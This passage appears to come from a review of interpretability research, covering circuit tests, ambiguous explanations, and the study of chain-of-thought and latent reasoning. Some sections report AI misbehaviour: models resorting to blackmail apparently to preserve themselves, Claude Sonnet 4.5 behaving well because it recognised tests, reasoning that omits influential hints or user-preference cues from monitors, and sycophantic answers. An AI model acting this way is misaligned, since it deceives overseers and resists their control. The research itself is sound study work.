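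Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers whose algorithms they knew, because a tool called Tracr had compiled a short program into the weights. One of these models computes the share of characters so far that are "x". It has a connection that carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which implies that the connection isn't part of the circuit, but setting the activation to zero destroys the positions, which implies that it is. An earlier study had defined the true circuit by setting activations to zero but searched for it by replacing them, and its three search methods all seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both the definition and the search, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

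Much of the instability therefore arises because different ablations test for different things. If researchers ablate by setting activations to zero, the circuit must contain everything the behaviour requires, including whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and not only what chooses between the two names. This is a good defence of circuits in general, but a figure like 87% means little until a researcher specifies the ablation. The wide variation between prompts also remains a problem, because a circuit that is right only on average may be the wrong explanation for most prompts.

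### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to do this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to accept either "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for them to examine every possible circuit.

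The researchers ran each circuit as a separate network and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The number can grow so large because even a single neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", but AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Each choice affects how we can interpret the neurons in the next layer, so the number of possible interpretations multiplies.

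The team also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network, including some for each algorithm. All 159 passed an intervention test perfectly.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. None of the networks had exactly one interpreted circuit.

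Some of this ambiguity arises because the test was lenient. A circuit qualified if it could compute XOR by itself, even if the rest of the network could too. If the test also required completeness, fewer circuits would qualify, but we still couldn't tell whether a neuron computes AND or OR.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on more logic gates at once, up to four. A language model has to perform a vast number of tasks, so it may have fewer alternative explanations. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. This finding doesn't settle the matter because that network had only one task, although the claim that the ambiguity disappears in large models still needs evidence.

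Two explanations of the same behavior can both be correct if they describe it at different levels of detail, as with "The model finds the state and then its capital" and a list of 257 neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of detail, and that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. The explanations for XOR are a problem because they conflict at the same level of detail.

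### Finding any algorithm in any network

The test by intervention that Méloux and colleagues used comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a network can be said to implement an algorithm. It requires that changing a variable in the algorithm have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. An algorithm for the Dallas question might have one intermediate variable:

state = the state that contains the city

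answer = the capital of that state

If we take the value of "state" from a run about Oakland and insert it into a run about Dallas, the algorithm returns "Sacramento". A researcher then swaps the part of the network's activation thought to hold the state in the same way and checks whether the network also returns "Sacramento". The share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's is called interchange intervention accuracy.

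To make the swap, the researcher needs a map from activations to variables. The simplest kind picks out certain neurons. A linear map picks out directions, and a more flexible one can itself be a neural network. Researchers often train the map to maximize the accuracy, so a high accuracy may reflect what the map has learned rather than how the language model computes.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this worry is justified. Under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The main ones are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has an activation that produces it. The map can then recover the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select an activation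 that produces that answer.

They also trained flexible maps on Pythia models, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. The match was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

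The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, so they did distinguish a model that could do the task from one that couldn't. Allowing only linear maps may also rule out few correct explanations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that holds such a variable in a non-linear form, though small recurrent networks do. But most studies have searched with linear maps, which could easily miss a variable held in that form.

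A linear map can also learn part of the task itself. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Testing the map on new material is a better safeguard. The flexible map's accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences hadn't appeared in training.

### Patches that create the effect they measure

Even a map that picks out a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden neurons. Here is a version with numbers. For an input x, the activations and the output are

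h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2 × h2 + h3

The output is therefore x, and it comes only from h3. The output doesn't depend on h1. It would depend on h2, but h2 is always zero, so the pathway through h2 is dormant.

Suppose we patch activations from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1, but only along the diagonal, the direction that points equally along h1 and h2. The two runs differ by 2 in h1 and by 0 in h2, so the patch adds 1 to each. This makes h1, h2 and h3 equal to 2, 1 and 1, and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Patching h3 would give the same output, so the diagonal appears to store x, even though the intact network never uses the pathway through h2. If we patch h1 and h2 completely instead, h2 stays at 0 and the output stays at 1.

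The same thing happens in language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a result from Makelov's team on the task with two names. Patching one direction in an MLP's activations lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP didn't lower it at all.

One way to detect the illusion is to remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patch again. In the example, this leaves only h2, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. Comparing the effect of patching the direction with that of patching the whole site also helps, but it isn't conclusive, because patching a direction that Makelov and colleagues judged genuine also had a larger effect than patching its whole site.

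Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. As Méloux and colleagues describe this argument, an explanation succeeds if it lets us predict and control the model. That may be enough for someone who wants to steer the model, but not for someone who wants to know how it reaches its answers when nobody intervenes.

Most interventions on features and lens vectors act along directions that involve many units, so they need these checks. Copying a single neuron's activation from another run can't activate a dormant neuron, because its value is the same in both runs. Working with neurons has this advantage, except when researchers scale a neuron to several times its normal activation.

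### Where does one circuit end?

All these tests depend on the researcher knowing which parts to test. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that researchers must decide on the smallest parts a circuit can contain before they search for one, and that they generally assume each part performs exactly one operation. Both choices are questionable. In Bushnaq's small model, for instance, the natural pieces of attention didn't match the attention heads.

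The same part can also belong to several behaviours. Claude 3.5 Haiku used its features for adding 6 and 9 both in a sum and in predicting the year of a journal volume. One could say the model has one addition circuit with two uses, or two overlapping circuits. The definition of a circuit as a subgraph doesn't favour either description. Unless the two descriptions predict different results for some experiment, the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

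Defining the right circuit as the smallest one that passes the tests would avoid the ambiguity, but finding that circuit is a hard computational problem. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small can be combined in 2^144 ways, or about 2 × 10^43, even without counting neurons. Search methods therefore take shortcuts, which can miss the smallest circuit. Suppose head C can do a task alone, and heads A and B can do it together. A search that tries removing C first will remove it, because A and B can still do the task. It then can't remove A or B, since each needs the other, so it returns a circuit of two heads when C alone would be enough.

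Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the computational complexity of circuit discovery, and conclude that listing all the circuits of a complex model is intractable. They suggest that mechanistic explanation may have fundamental limits. They also doubt that the smallest circuit should be preferred, since that rule would reject an entirely different explanation for having one extra node. Training rewards good predictions, not small circuits, so the model may not use the smallest circuit that could do a task.

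### Full understanding or useful results?

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these difficulties. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argues that the field should still try to understand neural networks completely, because a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, and a model's outputs may not reveal whether it is scheming. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, which shows a programmer directly what a program is doing.

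According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers have thought of, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao is optimistic about this because it leaves room for measurable progress. The circuit for Mary and John contains more than two dozen heads, each with 64 channels, and doesn't explain the MLPs. OpenAI's sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of roughly similar complexity, and their circuits passed a slightly stricter test. However, these are new models built to have small circuits, and Gao and colleagues hope to scale them up only to a fully interpretable model of moderate size.

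Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering because its progress disappointed them, as they explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They list self-repair among the obstacles because it prevents interventions from giving clean information. They now choose a concrete task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and judge each method by how well it does on the task.

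Their main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. To do this, they did not need to know the circuit by which the model recognises a test. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

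Someone still had to show that the vector removed the model's awareness of being tested and didn't simply make it behave worse. Google DeepMind mentions this as a core difficulty of such work, and resolving it requires a claim about what is happening inside the model. The two camps are therefore closer than they seem. The pragmatists accept a falsifiable prediction about a model's behaviour as a suitable task, and Gao wants explanations that pass harder tests. They differ mainly over whether a complete explanation is near enough to be worth pursuing.

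A more basic objection is that no faithful explanation of a large network could be simple enough to be useful. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that biologists keep trying to understand living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed. Potts concedes that interpretability has not yet done much for safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they did not use circuit analysis.

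The comparison with biology fairly answers the claim that understanding is impossible, but it doesn't help us choose between explanations. Méloux and colleagues had complete access to a network with six hidden neurons and could run any experiment on it, but they still had more than 45,000 explanations.

### Tests that could tell explanations apart

The most informative experiments are those for which rival explanations predict different results. If the neuron whose activation is 0, 1 or 2 computes OR, raising its activation from 1 to 2 should make no difference to the rest of the network. If it computes AND, lowering its activation from 1 to 0 should make no difference. If both changes make a difference, neither label is right, and the neuron is better described as counting the inputs that are 1.

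Predictions about new inputs are valuable for the same reason, especially predictions of mistakes, such as the prediction that a sparse model would fail on long nested lists. The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a relevant way. For example, Sutter's flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names and failed only when the names were new.

Researchers can also compile a model from a known program and check whether a method finds the right circuit, as long as they decide in advance which ablation defines that circuit. Compiled models are tiny and much tidier than trained ones, so success on them is a minimum requirement. In a more realistic version, which Google DeepMind recommends, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and another team tries to discover it. This tests whether a method can uncover something true about a realistic model, but even the team that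 planted the goal doesn't know the correct circuit.

Agreement between independent methods is also good evidence if it exceeds chance. If two methods each choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random, they will share between four and five on average. The methods also must not share sources of error. Attribution graphs and the neuron circuits in Llama agree about the Texas step, but both hold attention fixed, and both sets of researchers were looking for that step from the start. Agreement would be more convincing if two teams studied a question whose intermediate steps neither could guess, and wrote down their explanations before comparing them.

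## What happens when the reasoning is spread over thousands of written words?

Most circuits that researchers have found explain how a model produces a single token, but a reasoning model can write ten thousand tokens on a hard problem before it answers. The model runs a separate forward pass for each token, and the system then samples the token, picking it at random according to the model's probabilities.

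Layers, neurons and circuits all become harder to study when the reasoning is spread over thousands of written words. A result the model writes down is fed back in at the bottom layer, so a later step of the reasoning can happen in a lower layer than an earlier step. Gemma 3 27B needed about 286,000 neurons per token to predict text well, or nearly three billion activations over 10,000 tokens. Interpreting an attribution graph by hand takes one to two hours, so interpreting one for each token of a 4,000-token solution would take two to four working years.

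Sampling also breaks the chain of gradients that attribution relies on. Suppose the next word has a 30% chance of being "Wait" and a 70% chance of being "So". A slight change in an activation might raise the 30% to 31%, but the next pass still receives one word or the other, so no gradient passes through the choice. Attribution can follow attention back to earlier positions, but it treats the words there as fixed. If a neuron mattered because it made the model write "Wait", which led the model to find an error 2,000 tokens later, the graph for the final answer would omit that neuron.

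Some projects join many small graphs. *GraphGhost* (2025) traces an answer back to the tokens that contributed to it, then traces each of those back until it reaches the question. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each written step. Both explain the text that the model wrote on one run. On another run the model might reason differently, and the graphs from the first run don't show where that reasoning would have led.

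### Sentences as units

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied whole sentences in the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

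To measure a sentence's importance, they cut the solution just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They did the same with the sentence left in, and compared the final answers. They counted only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original:

importance = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows the more they differ. If the model is right 80% of the time with the original sentence and 40% of the time without it, and only one wrong answer is possible, the sentence's importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

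Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored higher than those that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, gives calculations the highest scores. The two methods differ, for example, on the problem of finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits with four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows a sharp rise in expected accuracy at that sentence, but interrupting the model there doesn't, because it hasn't yet done the conversion.

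A calculation can get a low score even when the answer depends on it. If someone removes the calculation, the model usually does the same one again, so there are few different continuations to compare. The score therefore shows where a solution could have gone another way.

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for signs of these sentences inside the model. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones about plans, doubts and checks. Ablating 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28% when the team chose the most concentrated heads, and to 37% when it mostly chose others from the same layers. With 256 heads ablated, the two results differed by only four points. Separately, the team blocked all attention to one sentence and measured the effect on each later one. The results correlated with those from resampling in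 19 of 20 solutions, but only at about 0.2 on average. These internal measures tend to agree with resampling but can't replace it.

A model may also bring an idea back after someone has removed it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. Without examining activations, they tested four reasoning models in a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. The stated motive therefore seems to have been mostly a rationalisation.

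They also compared adding handwritten sentences that discouraged blackmail with adding sentences of the same meaning that the model itself had produced in that context. The handwritten sentences had little effect, while the model's own sentences had a much larger one. Researchers who edit a chain of thought by hand may therefore underestimate how much the text matters, just as patching with unnatural activations can give misleading results.

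*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits linear equations that predict each step's log probability from the earlier steps. In tests on four reasoning models, the first and last steps were especially influential. By default the method removes one step at a time, so it could miss a step's influence when another step makes up for its removal.

### What does training for reasoning add?

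Resampling can show that the word "Wait" changed a solution, but not what made the model write that word. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes how reasoning models express uncertainty, test examples and go back to earlier steps, while ordinary models tend to work through the steps in order. Training may have created new mechanisms for these behaviors or taught the model when to use mechanisms it already had.

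Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the second possibility by trying to rebuild reasoning models from their base models, which had not yet had reasoning training. They trained a very small SAE on a reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they learned a steering vector that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.

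They then ran the two models side by side on the same text. Where both predicted the same next token, the system wrote it. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations selected a category, and the matching vector steered the base model. The score is the share of the gap in accuracy that this hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On grade-school word problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. The reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct solutions. Across four models trained this way and three benchmarks, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap, with steering on only about 5–12% of tokens. For five models whose training included imitating written solutions, the average recovery was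 11%. The contrast also holds for models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base, so differences between base models don't explain it.

Choosing categories at random lowered recovery to 20–28%, and using random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation also adds new ones.

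The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. Low recovery might mean that imitation created new mechanisms, or only that the search for vectors failed, as they acknowledge. Even for reinforcement learning, the two largest models recovered just 49–60% on competition mathematics. The hybrid also needs the reasoning model to run throughout. It was limited to 2,048 tokens per solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about much longer ones.

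Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in a version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They found a direction in the base model's residual stream that made the reasoning model backtrack when added to its activations, but adding it to the base model did not have this effect. In the experiments by Venhoff and colleagues, the hybrid for this same pair of models recovered essentially nothing. The two results are compatible if training built a new circuit that uses a representation the base model already had.

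### What the text leaves out

If models wrote down everything that shaped their answers, we could read the text and ignore the activations. A common test is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. When the hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the best-known result, from a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

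Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. But three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 13 percentage points.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) use a newer, stricter test in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They give a model evidence of the user's views, for example that the user is conservative, and check whether its reasoning states a decision to tailor the answer to them. A passing mention doesn't count. All 15 open models stated the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text appeared in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. This is a concern for people who monitor AI agents, because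 agents get much of their information from tools.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A model may also mention a hint while checking its answer, even though the hint didn't help produce that answer. These rates therefore don't measure how much of the reasoning is false, but they do show that the text can omit an influence strong enough to change the answer.

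Macar and colleagues studied how such an influence works, using 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each chain at various points and had the model continue without the hint in the prompt. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall. In the full set of responses, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. A reader who checks the text sentence by sentence could easily miss this, because part of the effect is that the model leaves out doubts it might otherwise have written.

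### Reasoning in vectors

Some models don't write out their intermediate steps, so there is no text to read. Two such designs, Coconut and CODI, use the vector from the last layer as the next input without turning it into a word, though CODI first passes it through a small network. Because there is no sampling between these steps, gradients can flow from one to the next.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained small models of both kinds to use six such vectors per problem. When they removed the vectors on two sets of logic problems, the answers almost never changed. Earlier research had suggested that Coconut searches several paths at once on such problems, but any search these models do doesn't depend on the vectors.

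The vectors did matter for arithmetic word problems, so the researchers read them with the logit lens. One problem asked for the total time spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The lens showed 30, then 40, then 70, the same steps a person would write down. Depending on the model, the researchers could read a complete correct solution for 65–93% of the problems it answered correctly and 24–36% of those it answered incorrectly. As a control, they also looked for solutions to other problems, and found them only 2–8% of the time.

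They also changed numbers in the prompt and checked whether the decoded results changed as expected. In 67% of the most readable model's correct answers, every step of the solution passed all three checks. This is better evidence than a list of plausible numbers, but it still doesn't show that the model used the decoded results. The models had also learned from written solutions, and one that developed its own way of reasoning in vectors might be much harder to read.

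*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a latent reasoning model settled on one answer and later switched to another in 32% of cases. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in wording or meaning to the question. Accuracy was higher in these cases, which the paper attributes to the switching, but only 52% of the switches ended at the correct answer.

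### Which layer, when the layers repeat?

Looped models reason by running the same layers several times for each token. Huginn has eight layers, of which the first two run once, the next four repeat, and the last two run once. With 16 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 steps. "Layer 3" can then mean either a set of weights or one of the 16 times the model applies them. Deleting the weights removes all 16 steps, and each neuron in the layer has 16 activations per token.

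*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* shows that the repeated layers can still have stable roles. Suppose a loop has two layers, one that halves a number and one that adds 3. If the number starts at 0, the second layer outputs 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, approaching 6, while the first layer's output approaches 3. Each layer's output settles to its own value, which repeats on every loop. The states of Huginn and two other looped models approached cycles of this kind, and each layer's attention settled into a constant pattern. In most of the models, one loop went through much the same stages as a full pass through an ordinary model.

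The extra loops often change little. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, studied eight looped models and found that attention heads kept their roles from loop to loop. In six of the models, 76–89% of the tokens in an answer were already the top prediction after the first loop and remained so in later loops. Predictions switched about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones. But most words in a written solution are easy to predict from the words before them, so the extra loops may still matter for the few tokens that require a step of reasoning.

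Reading the loops is also difficult. Ouro, another looped model, learns to predict the next token after every loop. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) argues that the model's intermediate states are therefore faithful snapshots of what it represents. But a snapshot of the current prediction may not contain the steps that led to it, which was also the tuned lens's weakness. Olszowiec and colleagues cite evidence that a Jacobian lens breaks down at the boundaries between Ouro's loops and works for only about two loops in Huginn.

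In Huginn, the result even depends on which of the repeating layers one reads. Lu, Yang and colleagues (*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, 2025) applied the logit lens to the output of the fourth repeating layer during an arithmetic problem and got words such as "friendships". When they passed the same state through the model's two final layers first, they got digits. They also examined 67 problems, such as 2 × 3 + 1, that Huginn had answered correctly. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result 6 should have become readable before the answer 7, but both became more readable together in the early loops. Lu and colleagues note that their tools could have missed a subtler process.

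### Do circuits matter less when models write?

Huginn's scores on grade-school word problems support the view that models now do most of their reasoning in written text. Without writing out its reasoning, the model solved 3.1% of the problems with four loops and 4.9% with 32, and 256 loops did no better. When it wrote out its steps, it solved 24.9% under the same strict scoring. Hu and colleagues likewise found that reasoning-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 used no more of their layers than the ordinary versions. Models also tend to write out reasoning they could do silently, according to *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026).

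Activations don't always add much to what the text already shows. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe on a version of Ouro to predict, from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, whether the answer would be right. When the comparison was between different questions, a language model that read only those 48 tokens predicted this about as well.

However, the model produces every written step through forward passes that nobody has read. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false cosine to match a user's suggested answer, its written steps looked normal, and only the attribution graph showed the division that produced the number. The text also can't explain why a model didn't express a doubt. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, a model mainly learns from reinforcement learning when to check its work or change course, and their hybrid model had to get that timing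 from the reasoning model's activations.

How much a circuit can add to the written reasoning depends on how much of a step fits into one pass. A long calculation doesn't fit, so the model has to write down intermediate results, which are informative to read. Trusting a hint or abandoning a plan may take only one pass, and the text may give no reason or a false one. Circuits are most useful for such choices, which resampling can help to find. In the problem about binary digits, a graph for the first words of sentence 13 would probably be more useful than graphs for hundreds of routine calculations.

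*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) already traces circuits only for chosen tokens and combines them into a compact graph for each sentence. But standard attribution graphs freeze attention, which is a bigger problem in a long solution than in a short prompt because the model has thousands of earlier words to draw on and may attend to one sentence and not another.
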